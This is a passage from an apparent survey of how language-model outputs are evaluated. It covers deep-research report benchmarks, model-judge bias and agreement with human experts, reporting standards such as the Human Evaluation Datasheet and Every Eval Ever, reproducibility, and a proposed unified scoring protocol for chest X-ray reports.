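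Criteria may also reduce the effect of differences in judges' strictness. The physician share of 2.4 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often physicians judged a criterion met. In Golchini and colleagues' emergency-department study, where reviewers gave general ratings from 1 to 5, the standard deviation in strictness was 16 to 20 percent of the scale. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but the smaller spread with criteria is consistent with narrower questions leaving less room for personal standards.

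But someone still has to decide what belongs on the list and how many points each item is worth. In the ankle example, suppose reply A meets every positive criterion except the question about walking, and reply B meets every one except the X-ray advice. A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.60. If the physician had given 8 points to the question and 4 to the X-ray advice, the scores would be reversed. The physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's data judged only whether replies met the criteria, so the 22.5 percent disagreement rate doesn't include disagreement about the points.

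## Long research reports: competing definitions of a correct report

Deep research systems search the web and write reports with citations, often thousands of words long. Two good reports on the same question can use different sources and stress different points, so it is hard to say what a correct one must contain. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *ReportBench* that there is no broad consensus on what makes a report good. Seven benchmarks for long reports, all published since 2025, each define success differently.

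### Where the standard comes from

ReportBench uses 100 published survey papers as its standard. A language model reads each survey and writes a request that the survey would answer. The system under test writes a report, and a program compares the report's sources with the survey's reference list. Precision is the share of the report's sources that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the report cites. Language models separately check whether the cited pages support the statements that cite them and whether the uncited statements are true.

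*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) also starts from expert texts, but compares their content with that of the system's output. Experts designed or validated a checklist for each of its 11 tasks. One task is summarizing a court case for lawyers, and its checklist includes the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought. One language model extracts what the expert's text says about each item, another does the same for the system's output, and GPT-4o compares the two entries. An item counts towards recall if the system's entry contains everything in the expert's, and towards precision if the expert's entry contains everything in the system's.

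Two benchmarks base their references on reports written by models. For *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 100 research tasks, but the reference reports came from Google's Gemini Deep Research. In *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), systems write reports about tables of industrial data. For the references, three language models each wrote a report, GPT-4o extracted 5 to 10 key points from each, and human annotators corrected and filtered these down to about five per question. The team rejected whole reports as references because analysts differ so much in style and structure. It argues that professional reports on the same table share their main points, but it took its key points from the models' reports.

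*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) use a weighted checklist for each task instead of a reference report. People wrote these checklists, much as physicians did for HealthBench. ProfBench's writers are professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The "experts" who wrote for ResearchRubrics have a strong technical background and chose topics they knew, but they aren't specialists in each one.

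*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest of the seven. It takes 40 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. A language model scores each report individually on some criteria and compares reports in pairs on others, including the quality of their reasoning and synthesis of findings.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the standard | What is matched | Who judges | What an unlisted but correct point earns |
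|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertLongBench | Experts wrote the references and designed or validated the checklists | Entries extracted from both texts for each checklist item | GPT-4o | Nothing, or a loss of precision if it falls under a listed item |
| ReportBench | Authors of published surveys | The report's sources and the survey's reference list | A program for sources, GPT-4o and Gemini models for statements | Credit for accuracy, but an unlisted source lowers precision |
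| DeepResearch Bench | Gemini wrote the reference reports and the criteria | Ratings of the report and the reference on each criterion | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Possible credit under broad criteria such as insight |
| ResearchRubrics | People with technical backgrounds | The report and a weighted checklist with penalties | A language model | Nothing, or a penalty if a criterion forbids digressions |
| ProfBench | Professionals in each field | The report and a weighted checklist without penalties | GPT-OSS-120B | Nothing |
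| T2R-bench | Models drafted key points and people corrected them | The report's sentences and the key points, plus its figures and the table | BERTScore, code-writing models and general language models | Lower coverage, but possible credit for general quality |
| CompareDR | Models adapted or drafted criteria and people revised them | Each report and its criteria, then pairs of reports | GPT-5.5 | Possible credit when compared with a rival report |

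### One report under seven rules

Suppose a council asks what would happen if it closed the town library. The reference answer covers four points: how much the closure would save, how many people use the library, what happened in other towns, and what would happen to the staff. A system returns a short, accurate report on the savings and the users. It also raises a consequence that nobody who prepared the reference answer had thought of. Many visitors claim benefits on the library's computers, so the council would have to pay for help elsewhere.

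Under ExpertLongBench's rule, the report covers two of four items, so its recall is 0.50. The point about benefits gets no credit if it fits no item. If the extracting model puts it under savings, the system's entry will contain something that the expert's doesn't, and the savings item will no longer count towards precision.

ReportBench compares a report's sources with those cited in an expert's survey. If the report cites six sources and two of them are among the survey's 40, its precision is 0.33 and its recall is 0.05. Good sources on benefit claims would count as misses if the survey didn't cite them. The report would still get credit for accurate statements, which ReportBench checks separately.

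DeepResearch Bench's judge rates both reports on criteria it wrote for the task. If the reference report gets 8 out of 10 overall and the library report gets 6, the library report's final score is 6/(6 + 8), or 0.43. If the judge rates the point about benefits as insightful and raises the 6 to 7, the final score becomes 0.47.

ResearchRubrics and ProfBench divide the points earned by the positive points available, as HealthBench does. Suppose ResearchRubrics gives the four expected points weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2. The report earns 9 of 14, or 0.64, but its score falls to 0.50 if the judge decides that the benefits are off topic and applies a 2-point penalty. ProfBench's weights run from 1 to 4, so it has no penalties. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the report would score 0.70 whether or not the judge considered the benefits off topic.

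T2R-bench's coverage formula can lower a report's score when a correct sentence is added, even though the report still covers everything it did before. The formula measures how specifically each sentence matches one key point rather than another, and averages this over the report. For example, if a report has one sentence for each of two key points, and each sentence has a similarity of 0.9 with its own key point and 0.3 with the other, the published formula gives a coverage of 0.19. Adding a correct sentence that has a similarity of 0.3 with both key points lowers the coverage to 0.15.

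Under CompareDR's rule, the library report's result depends on the report it is compared with. A conventional report that covers all four points would do better on the coverage criteria, but the library report could win on reasoning because it found a cost that the other missed. Of the seven rules, this one allows the most credit for an unexpected angle, though reasoning and synthesis together make up only 20 percent of the total score.

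Short reports lose points under most of these rules, as short answers do on HealthBench, but the effect may be small. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write more briefly, its reports became 31 percent shorter and its score fell by 3 points. Sharma and colleagues found weak correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Gemini's and OpenAI's reports. They couldn't tell whether longer reports scored higher because they contained more useful information or because the judge was biased towards length.

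### A score of 50 that isn't half marks

All seven benchmarks produce numbers that look like percentages, which has already misled researchers. DeepResearch Bench calculates

score = T / (T + R)

where T is the judge's rating of the report and R its rating of the reference. A report as good as the reference therefore scores 50 (after multiplying by 100), and a better one scores more.

Wang and colleagues treat 50 as the maximum score and conclude that Gemini, which scored over 48.5 on every measure, achieved more than 97 percent of it. Sharma and colleagues make the opposite mistake and treat DeepResearch Bench's top scores of under 50 as low. They cite those scores, along with the best system's 67.7 percent of the weighted criteria on ResearchRubrics, as evidence that current systems have fundamental limitations. But Gemini's 48.9 means only that its reports were nearly as good as the reference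 reports, which came from an earlier run of the same product, so the score can't show whether either set of reports was good.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that their benchmark, ProfBench, is about as difficult as HealthBench, because GPT-5 scored 65.9 on ProfBench and 67.2 on HealthBench. The two benchmarks use different criteria and weights, and only HealthBench deducts points, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

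Their main and stronger criticism of DeepResearch Bench is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference reports, drew up the criteria and judged the results, and a Gemini system came first. The setup may have favoured that system, or its reports may have been the best. Du and colleagues checked their method against human experts on 50 Chinese tasks with four systems. It agreed with the experts on 71.3 percent of pairs, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another (68.4 percent). This supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much the Gemini references helped the Gemini system.

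Readers can also lose track of who wrote the reference reports. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench as comparing outputs with "expert reference reports", although Gemini wrote them.

### The same systems on several benchmarks

OpenAI's and Google's deep research systems appear on several of these benchmarks. *DRBench Pro* (2026) collects published results, including scores from DeepResearch Bench II, whose criteria come from expert reports.

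| Measure | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, overall | 47.0 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| ResearchRubrics, with partial credit | 66.4 | 67.7 | 56.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench II, information recall | 40.0 | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| ReportBench, precision of sources | 38.5 | 14.5 | – |
| ReportBench, recall of sources | 3.3 | 3.6 | – |

Perplexity's system scores below the other two wherever it appears, but the order of the top two changes. Gemini's leads on the first two rows are under 2 points on about 100 tasks each, so they may be chance. OpenAI's lead in precision on ReportBench is harder to attribute to chance. Gemini cited about 32 sources per report and OpenAI about 10, and a system that cites more widely will include more sources that the survey doesn't cite, though those sources may be good. Recall is low for both because the surveys cite 153 sources on average, so ten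 correct choices would cover only about 7 percent of a typical list.

Two of the benchmarks also ask almost the same question, whether a cited page supports the statement attached to it, and their answers differ.

| Share of cited statements that the source supports | OpenAI | Gemini | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 78.0% | 81.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| ReportBench | 78.9% | 72.9% | GPT-4o |

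On each benchmark, the system from the same company as the judge scored higher. Favouritism may explain this, but the tasks also differed, the teams collected the reports at different times, and DeepResearch Bench counts repeated claims from one page only once. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give both judges the same reports.

### How well models apply a checklist

ProfBench includes the most detailed test of judges. The professionals marked whether reports by three systems (OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1) met each criterion, and Wang and colleagues had more than 40 language models do the same on half of the data. When two more professionals repeated the marking on 1,127 cases, chance-corrected agreement was 0.912. This is far higher than the agreement of about 0.37 among HealthBench's physicians, probably because many of ProfBench's criteria only require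 a report to state a particular fact, such as that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments.

The table compares four of the judges with the professionals. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The other columns show how many percentage points more or less often the judge marked criteria as met than the professionals did.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | o3's reports | R1's reports | Grok 4's reports |
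|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (mixed settings) | 78.7 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9 | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | 59.3 | −28.5 | −26.5 | −30.0 |

Nemotron was far too strict, but about equally so with every system, so its average scores would rank the systems fairly well despite being useless as absolute measures. GPT-4.1 nano was closer to the professionals overall, but it lowered o3's score by almost 14 points more than Grok 4's. In ProfBench's main results, o3 leads Grok 4 by 8 points, so a bias of that size could put Grok 4 ahead. OpenAI makes both GPT-4.1 nano and o3, so judges don't always favour their own company's models.

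Wang and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, as ProfBench's judge. It performed as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro when scored by agreement minus bias, and a full test cost $0.70 instead of $41.46. They picked its settings using the same data on which they report its performance, so it may do slightly worse on new reports.

Sharma and colleagues found that the wording of a criterion also affects how often their judges agree with people. Adding short examples raised agreement by up to 4 points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to 20 points or more, perhaps because the new wording changed their meaning. Allowing "partially satisfied" as a verdict lowered macro-F1 from 0.72–0.76 to 0.53–0.57. Some of that drop is expected, because three possible verdicts are harder to match than two.

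Judges can agree on the overall ranking of systems while ranking them differently on most individual questions. *Autorubric* (2026) tested two judges on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. Both ranked three systems in the same order overall, but they gave the same order on only 15 questions. Two judges ranking at random would agree on about 11.

### Which report people prefer

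Even an accurately applied checklist can miss what readers value, so Wu and colleagues compared CompareDR's verdicts with a person's preferences on 80 pairs of reports. They also tried three other methods, including the original scoring rules of the benchmarks that supplied the tasks.

| Method | Matches with the person, out of 80 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CompareDR | 69 | 77.5% to 93.8% |
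| GPT-5.5 simply compares the two reports | 67 | 76.3% to 91.3% |
| OpenRS, which writes new criteria for each pair | 63 | 68.8% to 87.5% |
| The original benchmarks' rules | 51 | 52.5% to 73.8% |

CompareDR's complex procedure matched only two more of the person's preferences than a plain request to GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original rules did clearly worse, though some of them used an older judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did almost as well on macro-F1 (0.589 compared with 0.602), which gives ties as much weight as wins. CompareDR identified none of the seven pairs the person judged equal.

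One reviewer made all 80 choices, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. The reviewer belonged to the project team, which includes several researchers from Meituan. Meituan makes LongCat, which came a close second among the nine systems in the main ranking. The reviewer didn't know which system had written each report, which reduced the risk of favouritism, but the reviewer could still have shared the rest of the team's taste in reports.

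Wu and colleagues also made 120 revised reports, a third of them better than the original, a third worse and a third equally good, and had people confirm the changes. CompareDR classified 65 percent correctly. DeepResearch Bench's method got 41 percent and the original benchmarks' rules got 36 percent, only a little better than the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing. All of these figures are probably too high, because the researchers set each method's threshold for a tie on the same reports.

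The choice of judge affects CompareDR too. On 20 tasks with four systems, DeepSeek's model ranked the systems in the same order as GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro put LongCat ahead of both OpenAI's system and Claude, which changed the order of two of the six pairs.

### Checking ScholarQA-CS2 against experts

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined such comparisons more closely. They work at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. Its score averages four measures: the share of expected points that a report covers, the share of its paragraphs that are relevant, and two measures of its citations. Language models write the list of expected points by pooling material from several candidate answers, an approach similar to TREC's nuggets.

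Five experts ranked reports by six systems, with two experts ranking each set of three reports. The benchmark's preferences matched the experts' on 51.6 percent of pairs, and the experts matched one another on 55.0 percent. The benchmark therefore agreed with the experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but this is partly because the experts agreed so little. Replacing the judge with five other models changed the result only slightly.

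The overall rankings were more similar. Both rankings placed the institute's own system first and Perplexity last, and 11 of the 15 pairs of systems were in the same order. Three of the four reversals involved Elicit, a research assistant that ranked second on the benchmark and fifth with the experts. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to one format to hide which system wrote each one, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports harder to read.

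Experts' overall preferences were a poor guide to whether each measure worked. When experts chose questions near their own field, their preferences agreed with the benchmark's measure of coverage on only 25 percent of pairs. When the same experts rated coverage specifically, agreement rose to 58 percent. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

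The agreement figures are hard to compare across studies. When Hwang and colleagues kept only two systems of very different quality, the benchmark agreed with the experts on 83.7 percent of pairs. With the two best systems, which were close in quality, agreement was 43.4 percent. The pairs behind CompareDR's 86 percent may have been easier to tell apart than those behind ScholarQA-CS2's 52 percent, so the two figures can't show which benchmark is better.

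Other studies report closer agreement on rankings. In *LifeSearch* (2026), human and checklist-based rankings of seven systems on 30 everyday tasks agreed on the order of 19 of the 21 pairs of systems. *MiroEval* (2026) found that people chose the same top three systems as its automatic method, though the human test used only five tasks. Changing the judge's instructions moved scores by less than 2 points and didn't change the ranking. These results suggest that a benchmark can rank systems reliably by its own definition of quality, but they don't show that two benchmarks with different definitions would agree.

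People do not necessarily write better standards than models. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to compare three checklists for each of 25 questions. The list pooled from many answers won 70 percent of its comparisons, a list that a model wrote without pooling won 40 percent, and a human-written list won 28 percent. The researchers asked the experts to value coverage, which favours the pooled list. Even so, pooling seems to have helped here, as it did at TREC.

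### Why one definition may not be enough

Much of the disagreement between these benchmarks is reasonable because readers need different things from a report. A lawyer reading a case summary needs to know the remedy, however original the rest may be. A researcher surveying a field needs the important papers, so an expert's source list is a fair but incomplete standard. Someone looking for a new way to think about a problem has less use for either standard.

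*FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked three senior financial professionals to rate how ready 75 model-written reports were for a financial institution to publish. All 75 got the lowest score, 1 out of 5, although the writing was generally fluent. The reports lacked things like an institution's name, a risk disclosure and proper page layouts. Most of the benchmark's 35 criteria are about these conventions, and a report that doesn't open properly scores zero whatever it contains. These rules make sense for a bank that sends reports to clients, but not for someone asking a research assistant a private question.

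Hwang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experts' disagreements. They argue that evaluation should take account of who the user is, because averaging the preferences of two experts who want different things from a report produces a standard that may suit neither. Developers can already test a system under several definitions. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), for instance, uses DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II, ResearchRubrics and the company's own benchmark.

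This defence covers differences that follow from a report's purpose, but not a reference that comes from one of the competitors or a coverage formula that lowers the score for a correct extra sentence. It also requires benchmark makers to state the purpose, which a title such as "deep research" doesn't do. The library report would be a poor choice as the council's only briefing because it leaves out the staff and the other towns, but it might be the more useful of the two for a councillor who had already read the standard briefing.

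## Reporting standards: what studies disclose and what a shared record can hold

Readers can account for differences in experts, criteria and judges only if studies report them. Two surveys from 2026 measured how often studies do so, and several groups have proposed forms, classifications and databases to make reporting more complete.

### What papers leave out

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts. They checked each paper for 20 items that a reader would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation. The table shows ten of these items, including those most often missing.

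| Item | Papers that don't report it |
|---|---|
| A calculation of how many outputs the study needed | 100% |
| Removal of unreliable judgments | 94% |
| A standard error or other measure of uncertainty | 90% |
| Ethics review | 89% |
| How many outputs the agreement figure is based on | 83% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | 70% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 54% |
| Annotation guideline | 48% |
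| Number of annotators | 23% |
| Name of the quality that people judged | 2% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items. Some gaps are harmless, since a study that removed no judgments has no removals to report, and Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16 items. But every study with human judges has to instruct them, so a missing guideline is an omission. Nearly all papers name a quality such as "coherence", yet about half don't show how the judges were supposed to apply the term. In RoSE, GPT-3 went from first place to last when only the judges' instructions changed.

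The survey gave credit for any information about an item, however brief, so the true gaps are probably larger. The exact percentages are uncertain because, in a test on five papers, the annotators' answers to yes-or-no questions had a kappa of only 0.51 with the lead researchers' answers. When a language model looked for guidelines, it matched the human answer for only 50 percent of papers. These results support using structured forms, because both people and programs have trouble finding details scattered through a paper and its appendix.

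None of the 20 items is about reference answers, and the survey excluded papers in which people only supplied data, so it can't show how often researchers report who wrote their reference answers.

### Unchecked judges and unexplained metrics

In the other survey, Yang and colleagues analyzed 3,334 papers. Of the papers from 2025, 46 percent used a model judge, but only about a third of those (16 percent of the year's papers) compared it with people. Across the whole period, 2020 to 2025, 179 papers used both model and human judges but didn't compare them. In about three-quarters of these, both kinds of judge rated at least one of the same criteria, so the researchers could have published a comparison without collecting new judgments.

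A model judge's agreement with humans on one criterion is also weak evidence of its agreement on another. In 70 manually reviewed papers, model judges typically agreed fairly well with humans on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

Papers are just as vague about automatic metrics. Two annotators checked 50 of the papers for a statement of what each metric was supposed to measure. They agreed that the papers included one for only 21 percent of the 183 metrics. When papers did explain ROUGE, some used it to measure relevance, and others used it to measure reuse of the source text or grammar and repetition.

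### Classifying "consistency" with QCET

Yang and colleagues collected 7,418 differently written names for evaluation criteria. This exaggerates the variety, because "coherence" and "Coherence" count as two. To group the names, they used QCET, a taxonomy of quality criteria that Belz, Mille and colleagues published in 2024. It classifies a criterion by three properties:

- what the evaluator compares the output with: nothing else, the input, a target output such as a reference answer, or something external such as facts about the world
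- whether the criterion is about correctness, about how good the output is, or about a feature that may or may not be desirable, such as formality
- whether it applies to the output's form, its content or both

Combining these properties and dividing the results further gives 111 specific criteria. Yang and colleagues added six, including creativity and the absence of harmful content.

Suppose a study rates summaries of the council story for "consistency". The word has at least four possible meanings, which QCET separates.

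| Meaning of "consistency" | Compared with | Place in QCET |
|---|---|---|
| The summary doesn't contradict itself | Nothing else | Internal consistency of outputs |
| The summary agrees with the article | The input | Consistency with input |
| The summary agrees with an editor's summary | A target output | The branch for quality relative to target outputs |
| The summary agrees with what the council did | The world | Factual truth |

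SummEval's definition belongs in the second row because it is a criterion of correctness that applies to content. Baumgärtel and colleagues cite SummEval, but the definition they print belongs in the third row. If both papers had given a QCET category, readers would have seen the difference at once.

Classifying criteria correctly requires knowing what the researchers meant by them. Yang and colleagues gave their language model the names of criteria without definitions, which they acknowledge as a weakness. The model put plain "consistency" under internal consistency, which is wrong for any study that follows SummEval. Two annotators gave a sample of the classifications average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5, but a category that fits a criterion's name can still be wrong for a particular study.

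Two studies in the same category can also apply different standards. Both might measure consistency with the input, but one might accept "about 5 million" for a budget of 5.2 million while the other marks it as an error. QCET records what kind of criterion a study used, but not how strictly its judges applied it.

### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, designed a form for describing a single experiment in which people judge texts. It has five parts:

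| Part | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| Paper and resources | Links to the paper, outputs and evaluation tools |
| System | Type of input and output, task and languages |
| Sample, evaluators and design | Number of outputs and how the researchers chose them, evaluators' expertise and training |
| Quality criteria | What quality the evaluators judged and how |
| Ethics | Ethical issues the study raises |

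The form covers much of what Mei and colleagues found missing. Its section on quality criteria records the definition evaluators received and the exact question they answered, which covers both the criterion and the central part of the guideline. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends filling in most of the form before a study begins, and its list of questions includes what evaluators see while they work. For the emergency-department study, the answer would be the triage complaint and notes from an earlier hospital stay.

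The datasheet deals with reference answers in less detail. It includes them as "human-authored stand-ins", meaning texts that evaluators judge as if a system had written them. That definition would cover the journalists' highlights in RoSE, which judges rated alongside the models' summaries, but not the German discharge letters when they serve as the references for ROUGE, because calculating ROUGE isn't a human evaluation. A researcher could complete the form for the clinicians' ratings in that study without describing who wrote the letters or what the writers knew.

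Completing the form also takes time, and Shimorina and Belz (2022) called the work "substantial" after researchers had tried it. Belz and Thomson (2024) revised the form in *HEDS 3.0*, partly so that different users would fill it in more consistently.

A completed form can still contain mistakes, and Mei and colleagues note that reviewers rarely check such forms. Their own paper gives two different results for what appears to be the same test of annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions. Its sample paragraph of good reporting, based on their study, gives 73 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.54, while the methods section gives 81 percent and 0.51.

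### Guidelines for medical studies

Medical journals have long used reporting guidelines, and two from 2025 apply to language models. TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, covers a wide range of medical uses. If people labelled data for a study, researchers following TRIPOD-LLM should report the annotation guideline with examples, the number and background of the annotators, and how well they agreed. CHART, by the CHART Collaborative, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers following it should define the reference standard they used to judge whether a chatbot performed well.

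CHART's requirement comes closest to what readers of a reference-based score need. But a study could meet it by naming "the treating physician's summary" as its standard, without saying what the physician knew.

### A database for benchmark results

The datasheet and the medical guidelines describe whole studies. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file format for individual benchmark results and a public database to store them. By May 2026, the database had results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, converted from 31 formats.

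Their main example is LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The first score came from HELM and the second from lm-eval-harness, two programs that run models on benchmarks and score the answers. MMLU's questions have fixed answers, so the 15-point gap can't come from experts' wording or judgment. The database keeps both scores and labels each with the program that produced it.

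A record has five blocks:

| Block | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, their relation to the model's developer, and whether the result comes from a run or a publication |
| Model | The model's name and developer, and the service or software that ran it |
| Configuration | Settings such as the limit on output length |
| Results | The scores, the metric, whether higher or lower is better, and any measure of uncertainty |
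| Individual items (optional) | Prompts, outputs, reference answers and the score for each item |

The format has room for some of the choices that affect reference-based scores, but not for all of them.

| Information | Place in the record |
|---|---|
| Text of the reference answers | A field in the optional block |
| Metric settings, such as stemming | Optional parameters of the metric |
| Model judge and its prompt | Dedicated fields |
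| Correctness criterion | No dedicated field, but it can go in a free-text description or the judge's prompt |
| Guideline for human judges | No dedicated field |
| Who wrote the reference answers, and what they knew | No dedicated field |

Contributors can put anything else under "additional details", but a program can't reliably search or compare information that each contributor enters differently.

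The fields for model judges would let a reader see at once when two HealthBench scores came from different judges.

The optional block can also hold a code for each item, calculated from the text of its prompt and its reference. If one study scores summaries of the council story against the first editor's reference and another uses the second editor's, the codes will differ, and a program could flag the mismatch even if neither study mentioned it. The reader would have to look at the stored texts to see whether the prompt or the reference had changed, and wouldn't learn who wrote either reference.

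### Empty fields

Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most published results. When they gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, the model's name was present in 100 percent of records, the metric's identifier in 77 percent, the service that ran the model in 27 percent, and the limit on output length in 23 percent. Without the equal weighting, the service was missing or unknown for 98 percent of results, most of which came from a website that collects research papers. A new field for reference authors would probably stay empty for most older benchmarks too, unless someone went back to the original papers.

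The format is still changing. The *Review summary* of a community discussion in July 2026 lists 79 open comments on it and none resolved. One participant proposed naming the creators of the dataset, the evaluation and the model in each record. This would be useful, but a dataset's creator often isn't the author of its references. For CNN/Daily Mail, researchers assembled the articles, but journalists wrote the highlights used as references. Another participant pointed out that the format doesn't distinguish a score for one language from an average over all languages, so readers can't always tell what a score covers.

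### Repeating a documented study

One test of good documentation is whether other researchers can repeat the study. ReproGen, a campaign in which teams repeated published human evaluations, asked participants to fill in the Human Evaluation Datasheet. Its successor, ReproNLP, extended the work to more kinds of language research.

The organizers' own research suggests that most human evaluations can't be repeated from published information alone. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues estimated that only 5 percent had enough public information and no serious obstacles to repetition. With help from the original authors, the share rose to about 20 percent. They also found that when researchers had repeated evaluations, both the scores and the conclusions often differed from the originals. The problem therefore affects rank comparability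 as well as absolute comparability.

Better forms would solve only part of this problem. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), a larger team that included Belz and Thomson searched for experiments to repeat in a coordinated study. Only 13 percent of the papers were suitable, and all but one of the experiments the team selected turned out to have flaws that made repeating them questionable. The team decided to standardize each experiment before having it repeated twice. A complete datasheet would have supplied the missing information and perhaps exposed the flaws sooner, but the flaws would still have affected the results.

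Automatic evaluations are easier to repeat, but attempts to repeat them can still fail. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the results with HELM's published records, item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs used the same recipe but had no test items in common, because a change in the order of the data had led the program to select different items. On another, HELM's published outputs for the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. The stored items made both problems visible, but Batzner and colleagues warn that a record without full details of how the model ran can't always reveal why results differ.

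### When disclosure is enough

Sometimes a full description does make two scores comparable. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, where lower is better. Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard test with one program and 8.79 with another. The first averages the model's total error over tokens and the second over words. If the total error is the same, a reader who knows both counts can convert one figure into the other:

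perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(number of tokens / number of words)

No formula can convert a ROUGE score against one editor's summary into a score against another's, because the change depends on the words in each output. The same is true of BLEU scores computed under different settings. A reader can see from SacreBLEU signatures that two settings differ, but needs the translations to calculate the score under the other setting.

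The next table shows what it would take to compare two studies that used the same test items but differed in one respect.

| Difference | What the reader needs | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token or per word | The two counts | Convert one score |
| ROUGE with or without stemming | Outputs and references | Rescore with one setting |
| References by different editors | Outputs and one set of references | Rescore against that set |
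| Different model judges | Outputs, the prompt and access to one of the judges | Have that model judge all the outputs |
| Different guidelines for human judges | Outputs and one guideline | Have people judge all the outputs again |

Every row except the first requires the outputs, so publishing them helps comparison more than any description of the method. But *Every Eval Ever* makes the block that holds outputs optional, partly because many sources publish only averages. Hospitals may also be unable to share outputs that contain patient details.

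The problem in the last row is the most expensive to fix. *MORQA* discloses that its English and Chinese raters followed different rules, so a reader can tell that GPT-4o's human scores in the two languages aren't comparable. But someone would have to pay an expert to reread the Chinese replies to find out how they would have scored under the English rule.

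## The parts of a unified protocol

Agreeing on a rule for judging outputs before a study takes less work than having experts judge everything again afterwards. A unified protocol would settle the choices that now differ between studies and give every team the same scoring materials. Standards bodies have started to publish guidance on this, and researchers have built several parts of such a protocol for particular tasks.

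### What official guidance covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide that the US institute released in January 2026. The guide covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. Its advice on reporting includes publishing results for individual items, releasing transcripts and qualifying claims, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to run each task several times, because an average can't show whether a system always fails on the same tasks or fails unpredictably.

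In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union) separates how systems produce outputs from how evaluators score them. Evaluators may prompt systems differently to see the best each can do, but they should always use the same criteria and graders.

However, the network's guide is for people who use existing benchmarks and does not cover how to build one. Evaluators who follow it will apply the same criterion to every system, but it gives no advice on who should write the reference answers or what those writers should know.

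### Seven parts

The "Still needed" entries in this table are inferences from the experiments on summaries, X-ray reports and medical answers, not requirements of a published standard.

| Part | What exists | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written criterion | Checklists, such as HealthBench's | Rules for level of detail, omissions and correct additions |
| Reference set | Public references, and a method for rewriting X-ray reports | Version numbers, facts about the writers, and checked equivalent versions |
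| Scoring code | SacreBLEU for translation, RadEval for radiology | Code tied to one version of the references |
| Judge | Advice to check model judges against people | One fixed judge per version, with its bias measured for each system |
| Anchor outputs | Saved outputs from WMT and RadEval | A fixed set that every study scores |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors and significance tests | A count of how often the ranking changes with the references or judge |
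| Public record | Every Eval Ever | Fields for the criterion and the reference writers |

### A criterion for chest X-ray reports

The findings section of a chest X-ray report is a good task for trying out such a protocol, because researchers already share images, references, code and a leaderboard. Jeong and colleagues group the differences between radiologists' reports under four headings: organization, completeness, granularity (level of detail) and language. A written criterion has to settle all four, and also what happens when a report omits something or adds something. It might look like this:

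| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Organization | The judge reads the findings and impression together, so it doesn't matter where a statement appears |
| Completeness | A report needs every abnormal finding that could affect treatment, and any normal finding that answers the doctor's question |
| Granularity | A report must name the lobe that contains a nodule, but measurements are optional |
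| Language | Synonyms and equally cautious phrases count as the same |
| Omissions | A missing required finding loses its points, and other normal findings can be left out |
| Additions | A finding that isn't in the reference has no effect on the score until a radiologist has checked the image |

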